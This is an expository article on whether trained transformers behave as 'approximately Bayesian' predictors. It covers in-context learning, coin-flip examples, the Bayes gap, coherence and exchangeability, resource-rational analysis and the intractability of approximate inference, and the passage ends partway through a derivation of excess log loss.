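# Whether "approximately Bayesian" explains the behavior of finite trained transformers

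## In-context learning and the Bayes-optimal predictor

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities as data arrive. Research since the late 2010s has shown that a network trained to predict sequences would make exactly the predictions of Bayesian inference if it had unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. No real network meets those conditions, so researchers tend to call trained transformers "approximately Bayesian". They still disagree about how much that phrase explains about the behavior of transformers.

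### Next-token training and in-context learning

A transformer's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A program feeds the network a sequence and, at every position, compares the network's forecast with the token that actually followed. It scores each forecast by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4, and infinite for zero. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of sequences.

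A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, but its predictions can still improve within a single input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA with no worked examples in its input, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, which typically meant 10 to 100 examples. They left open whether the model was learning a task from scratch or recognizing one it had seen in training.

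Recognition can be modeled mathematically by assuming that a hidden rule or parameter, called the latent task, generated each training sequence. The network receives only the tokens, so the early part of a sequence is useful mainly as evidence about the rule that generated the rest.

### A coin of unknown bias

In the simplest case, each training sequence is a list of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The latent task is θ, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each new sequence and not recorded.

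The prior is the distribution of θ before any flips, here uniform, or Beta(1,1). The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for a given θ. A particular run of 32 flips with 5 heads and 27 tails has likelihood θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. For this run the posterior is Beta(6,28), a hump with most of its weight between about 0.05 and 0.3.

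Predicting the next flip takes one more step because θ is still uncertain. The posterior predictive averages the probability of heads across all possible coins, weighting each coin by its posterior probability. With a uniform prior, this average is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), so after 5 heads in 32 flips, the probability of heads on flip 33 is 6/34, or about 0.176. The raw frequency is 5/32, or about 0.156. The prior pulls the forecast toward one half, and this effect shrinks as flips accumulate.

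A different prior would give a different forecast from the same flips. If every coin in the supply were equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, then 5 heads in 32 flips would make a bias of 0.2 almost certain, and the optimal forecast would be 0.2. Each forecast is optimal for a different supply of coins, and for a trained network the supply is whatever the training data contained.

### Why the posterior predictive minimizes log loss

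Minimizing average next-token log loss favors the Bayesian forecast, even though the training objective contains no explicit prior or Bayes' rule. For example, many different coins can produce training sequences that open with the same 32 flips, 5 of them heads. If the coins' biases are drawn from a uniform prior, 6/34 of these sequences continue with heads in the long run. The network receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same forecast, and a 6/34 probability of heads gives the lowest average log loss because it matches the actual frequency.

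Write p for the posterior predictive, q for the network's forecast, x₁,…,xₜ for the tokens so far, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\big)\big].$$

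The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the data, which does not depend on the network's weights. The second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p on every history that occurs in training. The posterior predictive under the true training distribution is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no other predictor has a lower expected loss. The second term is the Bayes gap, the usual measure of how far a network falls short of this optimum.

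Much of the Bayesian rule's advantage over the raw frequency comes in the first few tokens. After a single head, the raw frequency gives another head probability 1. Since a third of such sequences continue with tails, its expected loss is infinite. After 5 heads in 32 flips, its expected loss per forecast is only about 0.002 bits higher than the Bayesian rule's.

Small transformers learn the coin rule. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 511 flips with uniformly drawn biases. They then gave it a prompt of 32 flips with 5 heads, let it generate 450 more flips, and repeated this 1,000 times. The distribution of the share of heads across the completed sequences closely matched Beta(6,28).

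Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, checked that such networks also learn the prior. They trained one transformer on coins with biases drawn uniformly and another on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, then ran both on the same sequences from coins of the second kind. Over 256 forecasts, the second network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, and the 0.003-bit discrepancy is well within the sampling error.

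### Training on samples from a prior

The general argument for sequence models goes back to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report that extends the coin procedure to any family of tasks. Each training step draws a latent task from a prior, draws a sequence from that task, and updates the network on its log loss. The network's memory is reset before the next step. Because the loss depends only on the sequence, training averages over tasks without anyone having to compute the average, which is intractable for many priors that are easy to sample from.

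They also looked inside a small recurrent network, an older design that carries a memory state from one token to the next, after training it on runs of ten flips. The ideal predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, because reordering the flips doesn't change their joint probability, a property called exchangeability. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should therefore lead to the same memory state. When plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states very nearly formed the lattice of counts that the theory predicts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) followed up with prediction problems and bandit problems in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among gambles with unknown payoffs. Trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, meaning that one could approximately simulate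 the other.

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned the same idea into a statistical tool, the prior-data fitted network. The user writes a program that simulates datasets from a chosen prior, and a transformer is trained on them to predict held-out labels from the other data points. Müller and colleagues proved that the training loss equals a constant plus the expected divergence of the network's predictions from the posterior predictive, and therefore that the best-fitting network matches the posterior predictive exactly if some setting of the weights can represent it.

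The cleanest test in "Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" used Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact posterior predictive can be computed. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with the number of simulated training datasets. With a richer prior that had no exact formula for the posterior predictive, the network came closer to it than two standard approximations did and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

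### From designed priors to language

In all of this work the experimenter chooses the prior, but nobody chooses one for a language model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that ordinary text supplies it. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. In their model each document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, in which a nationality follows a name. Predicting the document well requires inferring the concept. When a prompt lists several people with their nationalities and ends on a new name, the same inference identifies the biography concept, and the prediction of the last person's nationality is a posterior predictive over concepts.

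The difficulty is that prompts are improbable sequences under the training distribution. After giving a person's nationality, a real biography goes on to their occupation, while a prompt jumps to another person. Xie and colleagues modeled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unobserved states emit the tokens. They proved that as examples accumulate, the posterior still converges on the right concept and the error falls to the lowest possible rate, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

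The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so it is a theorem about the distribution, and whether trained networks share this property has to be tested. Xie and colleagues tested it on GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens built from five concepts. Transformers became more accurate with more examples and with longer examples. Accuracy no longer rose with more examples when all training documents came from a single concept, and in-context learning failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set. The Bayesian account predicts both failures, because a single concept leaves nothing to infer and the prior gives no weight to concepts outside the training set.

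### Amortized inference

Classical Bayesian software starts over for every dataset, often with a long run of random sampling, whereas a trained network reuses the computation done in training. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortized inference as the reuse of earlier inference solutions, or other precomputation, to solve later problems faster. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews a version in which training a network takes a lot of computation, but each later dataset needs only one quick pass through it. Its example is a NASA satellite that records about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide.

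*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes in-context learning as amortized Bayesian inference, in the sense that the model learns an inference rule during pretraining and reuses it on every prompt. But the same weights have to handle every possible history, and the loss formula above weights each mismatch by how often its history occurs. A large error on a rare history adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to remove it.

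### Three idealizations

The posterior predictive minimizes the loss, but concluding that the trained network computes it requires assuming enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimization. Enough capacity means that some setting of the weights computes the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues note that a recurrent network's memory must have room for whatever summary of the past the forecast depends on, which is two counts for a coin and far more for text. Perfect optimization means that training finds the best setting, whereas real training follows local improvements from a random start and stops when the training budget runs out.

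Unlimited data is a subtler requirement, because an endless supply of sequences can still come from a few tasks. If training draws endless fresh flips from only eight coins, the Bayes-optimal predictor has a prior over just those eight biases and is called the memorizing predictor. The generalizing predictor has the wider prior from which the eight coins came. Aswadi and colleagues recount that transformers shift from the memorizing predictor toward the generalizing one once the number of training tasks is large enough, even though the memorizing predictor remains optimal for the training data.

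Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only histories that can occur in training. The loss does not constrain the forecast on any other history, such as a sequence longer than any in the training set. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) accept that all of these limits apply to frontier language models. They still expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, and therefore consider it a fundamental mechanism to understand.

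The claim that trained transformers are approximately Bayesian is right about average loss over the training distribution almost by definition, since a lower loss means a smaller Bayes gap, the difference between a model's loss and that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. But a small gap does not guarantee that a model will match that predictor in any particular behavior. In one GINC setting, a 16-layer transformer and a much smaller recurrent network had nearly the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33 and 1.35. Given prompts of 64 examples, the transformer was right 84.7% of the time and the recurrent network 95.8%. The two networks have the same Bayes-optimal predictor and almost the same Bayes gap, so neither explains the 11-point difference in accuracy. This leaves open what the Bayes-optimal predictor can still explain when the idealizations fail, as they always do.

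## What "approximately Bayesian" can mean and when it explains

"Approximately Bayesian" can refer to at least four claims about a trained network, which concern its loss, the consistency of its forecasts, its internal computation, and whether it performs as well as its size and training allow. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

### Four claims and what would refute them

The claim of near-optimal loss is that the network's Bayes gap is small on its training distribution. A measured gap above a stated tolerance refutes this claim, provided the test sequences are drawn from the whole prior. Feder and Urbanke note that the gap can be negative when a tester holds the latent task fixed. For example, if every test coin is fair, a predictor that always forecasts one half has a lower loss than the Bayes-optimal predictor for a uniform prior over biases, which is optimal only on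 average over that prior.

Coherence is the claim that the network's forecasts obey the constraints of Bayesian inference. For coin flips the main constraint is exchangeability, which means every ordering of 5 heads and 27 tails must give the same forecast for flip 33. If shuffling the flips changes the forecast, the claim is false. But the constraint depends on the prior. In a Markov chain each token depends on the one before, so the exact Bayesian forecast can change when the data are reordered. Aswadi and colleagues explain that reordering such a sequence is guaranteed to leave the forecast unchanged only if it preserves the first token and the count of every transition from one token to another.

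A network can satisfy either claim and fail the other. Always forecasting one half is perfectly coherent, and on coins with uniformly distributed biases it ends up about 0.28 bits per flip worse than the optimum. The opposite failure is the common one in language models, whose forecasts often change with the order of the examples in a prompt. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, which they call the structural standard. They argue that the loss, their operational standard, matters more for prediction, and they proved a link between the two. If b is a Bayesian forecast that ignores order and q_g is the network's forecast under ordering g, then in natural-log units

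$$\mathbb{E}_{g,g'}\big[\mathrm{TV}(q_g,q_{g'})^2\big]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big].$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for a coin is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. Forecasts that are all close to b cannot be far from each other, but the square makes this limit loose. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.5 and a network outputs 0.42 for one ordering of the flips and 0.58 for another. The two forecasts differ by 16 percentage points, which a test for exchangeability will detect, yet each has an expected loss only 0.019 bits above the optimum.

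Posterior computation is the claim that the network internally forms an approximate distribution over latent tasks and derives its forecast from that distribution. Matching forecasts cannot establish this. A network that counted heads and flips and applied the rule (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) would match the Bayesian forecast exactly without computing a distribution over biases. Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two unknown coefficients. After a single observation, two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), but different shapes. For a new input of (1, −1), the forecast distribution has one peak under one posterior and two under the other. Both forecast distributions have the same average, so an experiment that compares only average predictions could not distinguish the two posteriors.

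Tests of posterior computation therefore need more than single forecasts. The claim would be weakened if an experimenter altered the internal quantities that supposedly encode the posterior and the forecasts stayed the same, or if the network's long generated continuations implied a distribution of latent tasks unlike the posterior. The second test is valid only when the network's own distribution is close enough to exchangeable. Natural language has no known posterior to compare with. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that this is why earlier work could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorized templates.

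Bounded optimality is the claim that no other network under the same stated limits has a lower expected loss. To refute it, someone has to produce a better network, for example by training the same architecture on the same budget from a different random start. A bounded-optimal network can have a large Bayes gap and violate exchangeability.

### The triviality objection

One version of coherence is free. A network that outputs next-token probabilities also assigns a probability to every whole sequence, namely the product of its forecasts along the way. Aswadi and colleagues cite the theorem that guarantees that this joint distribution exists and is unique. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last token gives back the network's forecast for that token:

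$$q(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{q(x_{1:t+1})}{q(x_{1:t})}.$$

So every such network, even one with random weights, conditions exactly on its own joint distribution. If any prior is allowed, all forecasts are Bayesian. For example, a predictor with the gambler's fallacy might give probability 0.9 to the opposite of the last flip. Its forecasts are badly wrong for coins, but they are the exact posterior predictive for anyone certain that the flips come from a process that alternates 90% of the time.

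The claim that a transformer is approximately Bayesian is more informative when the prior comes from somewhere other than the network's behavior, such as the program that generates the data in a training experiment. Restricting the claim to some class of distributions also makes it more informative. For example, by de Finetti's theorem, an endless sequence of coin flips is exchangeable only if it is equivalent to drawing a coin from some prior and flipping it repeatedly, which rules out the gambler's fallacy. Training on exchangeable data does not guarantee that the network's own distribution is exchangeable, so researchers have to check that it is.

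"Approximately" can be just as uninformative, because every predictor that never gives probability zero to a possible token is some finite distance from the Bayes-optimal one. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2018), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues distinguish three things a stated bound might limit: how much the output differs from the ideal output, how much worse it scores, or how often it differs at all. A predictor can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a predictor that matches the ideal on 99% of histories but gives the true token probability zero on the rest has infinite expected log loss.

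The tolerance also has to be small compared with the distance between the Bayesian rule and other plausible predictors. After 5 heads in 32 flips, a network within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian rule could be forecasting with the raw frequency of heads, which is also within 0.01 bits of the rule.

### Whether the ideal or the departure explains

Psychologists have long argued about whether an ideal can explain the behavior of a mind that falls short of it. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue that it can. If people's behavior matches the optimal solution to a problem, they argue, the match may be why people behave that way. They call this a teleological explanation, or one based on function, and compare it with aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly without describing muscle or bone. They do not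 think that people calculate optimal solutions. An algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference may not look Bayesian, such as one that uses remembered examples in place of a prior and their similarity to the new case in place of the likelihood.

Physics has many explanations of this type. The law of free fall in a vacuum explains why a hammer and a coin dropped together land at almost the same time, even though both fall through air. The argument suits transformers better than people, because functional explanations in psychology have to assume what evolution and learning have optimized, whereas a transformer's objective is written in its training program, and the posterior predictive provably minimizes it.

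Showing that a behavior is optimal does not show that the network behaves this way because it is optimal, as van Rooij and colleagues point out about rational explanations in general. An experimenter can test the second claim for a network by changing the prior and training again, which nobody can do with human evolution. Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks passed such a test, since their losses differed by almost exactly the amount that the two priors imply.

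Bowers and Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that theories of optimal minds and of merely good enough ones will necessarily make similar predictions, so data that fit the optimal theory often fit its rivals equally well. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) likens the attempt to explain cognition from rational principles alone to behaviorism, which also set mechanisms aside. The same argument applies to neural networks. Every competent learner trained on the same data approaches the same predictor, so only departures from that predictor can distinguish the learners. These departures come from architecture, data and training.

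Van Rooij and colleagues put the point more sharply, arguing that if a mind runs a heuristic whose outputs differ from the ideal, the function that describes the mind is the one the heuristic computes. The ideal may serve as a working hypothesis until someone finds that function, but it is not the final description. Griffiths and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, saying that a correct account of the mechanism should fit behavior better than a correct account of the function, because only the mechanism accounts for the deviations.

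Much of the disagreement is about which question needs an answer. The Bayesian ideal explains why networks of quite different designs give nearly the same forecast after the same coin flips, because all competent learners share that ideal. For the same reason, it can't explain why two networks trained on the same data differ, as the recurrent network and the transformer did on Xie and colleagues' GINC prompts. In other cases, behavior depends both on the ideal and on influences that pull the network away from it, much as a falling feather's path depends on both gravity and drag. The ideal is then part of the explanation, but only if someone can also say how strong those other influences are.

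### Four tests of explanatory weight

Four tests follow from these arguments. They apply case by case, and an account can pass some and fail others.

Most basically, the predictions must be fixed in advance. Bowers and Davis complained that modelers can alter priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behavior looks optimal. Griffiths and colleagues answered that each particular Bayesian model is falsifiable, while the general framework, like the germ theory of disease, is judged by whether it generates useful models. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that a good fit is still weak evidence for a model's prior and likelihood, since another pair would probably fit as well. Marcus and Davis (2013) likewise found that several probabilistic models often apply to the same task and that some published fits depended on unprincipled choices made after the fact.

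Controlled training experiments can avoid the problem of adjustable priors, because the experimenter sets the prior and the likelihood before training, and log loss takes the place of a utility function. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of symbols, each following its own independent process. Then they scrambled the labels. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fit such data fully. Using only the prior, and fitting nothing to the transformer's behavior, they calculated that this predictor's loss would stay about 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the source. The transformer's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits. The problem remains for language models, because no one can write down their prior.

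An account with adjustable parameters should have few of them relative to the amount of behavior it fits. Suppose a network forecasts a 0.5 probability of heads after seeing 5 heads in 32 flips. A Beta(23,1) prior, which strongly favors heads, gives exactly that forecast, (23 + 5)/(24 + 32) = 0.5, even though the forecast looks like a clear failure. Because a Beta prior has two free parameters, it can be chosen to match any single forecast between 0 and 1, so one forecast cannot refute the Bayesian account. A second measurement could refute this particular prior, which also implies a forecast of 23/24, or about 0.96, before any flips. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) fits a model with three free parameters to transformers' forecasts across many training conditions, so it has far fewer parameters relative to the behavior it fits.

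The account should also beat strong non-Bayesian rivals. Chlon and colleagues compared language models' forecasts with the Bayesian forecast and with plug-in rules, which estimate the frequencies from the data so far and treat the estimate as the truth. The forecasts were closer to the Bayesian one than to the maximum-likelihood rule, most clearly when there were few examples. But the maximum-likelihood rule is a weak rival, since it gives probability zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Their other rule for discrete data adds one to every count. For a coin, that is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior, so testing against it compares two priors. A stronger rival would be a simple heuristic with no flaw on short sequences and no Bayesian derivation.

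Finally, the deviations should follow from stated limits. Otherwise, a researcher could label any mismatch an approximation error. If the researcher specifies in advance how much memory a network can use, and works out which forecasts will be less accurate and by how much, then errors that match those predictions are evidence for the account.

### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a procedure for deriving deviations from limits. Their complaint about much earlier work on "bounded rationality" is that it did not specify the bounds, which left infinitely many possible mechanisms. They start from an idea in AI research, bounded optimality: a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. For a mind making a single judgment, the best procedure h* is

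$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\;\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}],$$

where H is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, u is the value of the resulting judgment, and the cost covers time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else.

The researcher first describes the problem and its ideal solution, then specifies the algorithms the mind might run and the resources each one uses, and finds the one that best trades off accuracy against resource use. The researcher then compares that algorithm's predictions with data. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the assumed problem or the assumed limits and repeats the process, or stops if the assumptions are realistic enough.

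The revision step has the same problem as an adjustable prior, because a researcher who keeps changing the limits can make almost any behavior optimal. Still, the method can make predictions that turn out to be wrong. For quick perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, other researchers calculated how much evidence people should gather to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than that before deciding, although the usual complaint is that people decide too quickly.

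For a transformer the formula becomes simpler. A network of fixed size performs the same operations on an input of a given length whatever its weights are, so the cost term is a constant and drops out. The limits enter only through Q, the set of predictors that some setting of the weights can compute. With log loss as the measure of value and p as the posterior predictive, the bounded-optimal network is

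$$q^*=\arg\min_{q\in Q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}))\big],$$

the member of Q with the smallest Bayes gap. The Bayesian ideal stays in the formula as the target, and Q determines how far the best available network misses it.

A simple example is a coin predictor that can use only the last eight flips. Its best strategy is to apply the Bayesian rule to those eight, which gives (heads in the last eight + 1)/10. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it forecasts 0.6 if all five heads came in the last eight flips and 0.1 if none did. A predictor with full memory forecasts 0.176 in both cases. Over uniformly drawn coins, the short memory adds about 0.046 bits to the expected loss on flip 33. The short-memory predictor violates exchangeability badly, yet it has the lowest loss that its memory allows. From the memory limit alone, we can calculate the size and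 direction of its error for every ordering.

Whether a network is bounded-optimal depends on which limits are counted. If more training would lower its loss, the network is not bounded-optimal for its architecture, although it might be for its architecture and training budget together. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar allowance for people in a relaxed version of their formula, where the best procedure is optimal only relative to the information that experience and evolution have supplied about the environment. Even then, they do not expect people to reach it, because the processes that adapt the mind are also limited.

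### When approximation is itself intractable

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that when exact Bayesian inference would take too long, a good approximation often provably would too. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses most likely to be true given some observations and a network of probabilistic dependencies. This problem is NP-hard, so if P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the input. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or even one whose probability exceeds some fixed threshold.

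Forecasting requires probabilities instead of a single best explanation, but these are also hard to compute. Van Rooij and colleagues cite proofs that computing probability distributions in Bayesian networks is NP-hard and that approximating them is no easier. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that approximation by random sampling is also intractable in general.

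Modelers often find that their approximate algorithms run fast and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the theorems concern all possible inputs, while the algorithms do well only on a subset of inputs for which the problem is easy. One such subset is dependency networks with bounded tree width, meaning roughly that their graph of connections is close to a tree. Even exact inference is tractable on these networks, so it is the restriction on inputs that removes the difficulty, with or without approximation.

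The hardness results do not apply directly to a trained transformer, which deals only with sequences from its training distribution. In the search for the most probable explanation, the input can include any dependency network, while a transformer's training data have one fixed structure. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, while the training loss is an average in which hard cases may be rare.

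Experiments show that transformers can nearly match a Bayesian predictor even when exact Bayesian prediction requires summing over a huge number of possibilities. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 labels stands for a different pair of symbols, and every sequence uses a new hidden assignment of labels to pairs. There are about 21 trillion possible assignments, or 259 million after merging those that differ only in the names of the symbols, and the Bayesian predictor has to sum over all of them. Eight-layer transformers, which make each prediction in a single pass, had an expected loss only about 0.002 bits per token above the Bayesian predictor's after 1,024 tokens.

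But a single training distribution can also contain hard problems. Suppose a program picks a random secret, applies a one-to-one function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, and prints the result followed by the secret. Producing millions of these sequences takes little computation. The Bayes-optimal predictor inverts the function and predicts the secret with certainty. If the function really is hard to invert, as much of cryptography assumes, no network of practical size can come close to that accuracy, however long it trains.

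Amortized inference does not remove this obstacle. To the suggestion that evolution or learning does the hard computation ahead of time, Van Rooij and colleagues replied that the mapping from inputs to outputs is itself intractable, however a mind acquired it. Storing every answer in advance would help, but not if the system has to handle an unlimited number of new inputs. A transformer faces the same problem because most prompts, apart from very short ones, are new to it, and it still has to compute each forecast when the prompt arrives.

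Whether a trained network faces the worst case therefore depends on its data. In the coin task, the forecast needs only two counts, so intractability cannot explain a network's errors. Text varies more in difficulty, and includes arithmetic problems and puzzles followed by their solutions. For some of these, the Bayes-optimal forecast may be too hard for any practical network to compute, in which case the bounded optimum is the more realistic standard.

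Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it can be accurate to describe a system as behaving "as if" it computed an intractable ideal, but only over a normal range of inputs where a tractable function gives the same outputs. Outside that range, the ideal and the tractable function must differ on infinitely many inputs. A claim that a transformer is approximately Bayesian needs a stated range of inputs and a stated tolerance. Prompts unlike the training data may well fall outside that range.

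## Measuring a model's distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor

Stating a tolerance requires a measure of distance. The standard one, the Bayes gap, is an average over prompts and evaluates only the model's forecasts. Researchers need other measures to determine which prior a network has learned or what it treats as still uncertain.

### Excess log loss as a divergence

Take a single history h, such as two heads in two flips. Suppose that among all the sequences that begin with h, the next token is x with frequency r(x|h). The model gives x the probability q(x|h), and the Bayes-optimal predictor gives it p(x|h). The model's expected excess log loss on this history is

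$$\sum_x r(x\mid h)\,\big[-\log q(x\mid h)+\log p(x\mid h)\big]=\sum_x r(x\mid h)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid h)}{q(x\mid h)}.$$

This holds whatever the frequencies are. On data from the training distribution, r equals p, because the posterior predictive is the conditional probability of the next token when latent tasks come from the training prior. Replacing r with p turns the sum into the KL divergence from p to q. Averaging over the histories that the training distribution produces then gives the Bayes gap from the earlier loss formula:

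$$\text{Bayes gap}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\big].$$

For coins with uniformly distributed biases, the Bayesian forecast for heads after two heads is 0.75. A model that forecasts 0.70 has a log loss 0.100 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's when the next flip is heads and 0.263 bits lower when it is tails, because it gave tails a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Heads follows three quarters of the time, so the model's loss is about 0.009 bits higher on average. A model that forecasts 0.90 has a loss 0.263 bits lower on heads but 1.322 bits higher on tails, for an average excess of about 0.133 bits. Its forecast is three times as far from 0.75 as the first model's, but its average excess loss is about fifteen times as large.

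*TabMGP* (2025) traces the optimality result behind this identity to the statistician Aitchison, who showed in 1975 that the posterior predictive minimizes the average divergence from the true data distribution.

In the proof by Müller and colleagues, training loss equals the model's average divergence from the Bayes-optimal predictor plus a constant, which is that predictor's own loss. A researcher who can't compute the constant can still tell which of two models is closer to optimal, since the constant cancels, but not how far either one is from it. Most exact measurements therefore come from artificial tasks where the posterior predictive can be computed.

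The gap between a model's loss and the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss can be small compared with the random variation in loss between sequences. Feder and Urbanke reduce this noise by running both predictors on the same test sequences and averaging the difference in loss on each sequence. For sequences from a Markov chain, they also score each forecast against the true probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of the one token that occurred.

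### The error that no model can remove

A model with no Bayes gap still makes errors, because the prompt rarely identifies the latent task completely. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these errors from the Bayes gap for squared loss. Their prompts contain input–output pairs produced by a hidden function f plus noise, followed by a new input x. They score the model's prediction M by its squared distance from f(x), the value without noise.

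Let m be the posterior mean of f(x) given the prompt. Then

$$(f(x)-M)^2=(M-m)^2+(f(x)-m)^2-2(M-m)(f(x)-m).$$

The prompt fixes both M and m, and f(x) − m averages to zero over the posterior, so the last term drops out. What remains, averaged over prompts, is

$$\text{risk}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-m)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid \text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

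Suppose we score each forecast against the coin's true bias. After two heads, the posterior is Beta(3,1), with mean 0.75 and variance 0.0375. A forecast of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.0025 + 0.0375 = 0.0400, and a forecast of 0.90 has 0.0225 + 0.0375 = 0.0600. No forecast can have an expected squared error below the posterior variance, which only more flips can reduce. That variance is about 0.083 before any flips and 0.004 after 5 heads in 32 flips.

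Wakayama and Suzuki prove upper bounds on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer, but the decomposition itself holds for any bounded predictor and extends to the wider class of Bregman losses. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, extends the definition to log loss, where the gap is again the model's risk minus the Bayes-optimal predictor's. The remainder then includes not only uncertainty about the task but also the randomness of the next token.

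Feder and Urbanke remove that randomness by measuring regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the latent task. On data from the training distribution, a model's regret is the Bayesian predictor's regret plus the Bayes gap. After two heads, the Bayesian predictor's regret averages 0.150 bits. Forecasting 0.70 adds about 6% to this unavoidable regret, while forecasting 0.90 adds almost 90%.

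Comparing a transformer's gap from the exact Bayesian estimator with that estimator's own regret gives the gap a scale and helps in choosing a good test. *Universal priors* (2026) makes this comparison on a problem where even the prior over the unknown quantities is uncertain, using only training distributions on which the exact estimator has substantial regret. The transformer's difference from the exact estimator was very small relative to that regret. On an easier problem, any two good estimators would be close to the truth and therefore to each other. Because the transformer and the exact estimator agreed even where both were substantially wrong, their agreement is better evidence that the transformer was following the Bayesian estimator.

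A model's measured distance from optimal depends on which predictor is used as the reference. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression problems. With enough training, its error closely tracked that of the Bayesian predictor that has to infer the problem type. After a few examples in the prompt, its error also approached that of a second predictor that is told the type. If they had used only the second predictor, the unavoidable uncertainty at the start of each prompt would have looked like a failure of the transformer.

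### Why the difference in loss can turn negative

The derivation of the KL identity used the training distribution in one place, where the actual frequencies r became the Bayesian forecast p. On other data, the model's excess loss on a history is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p),$$

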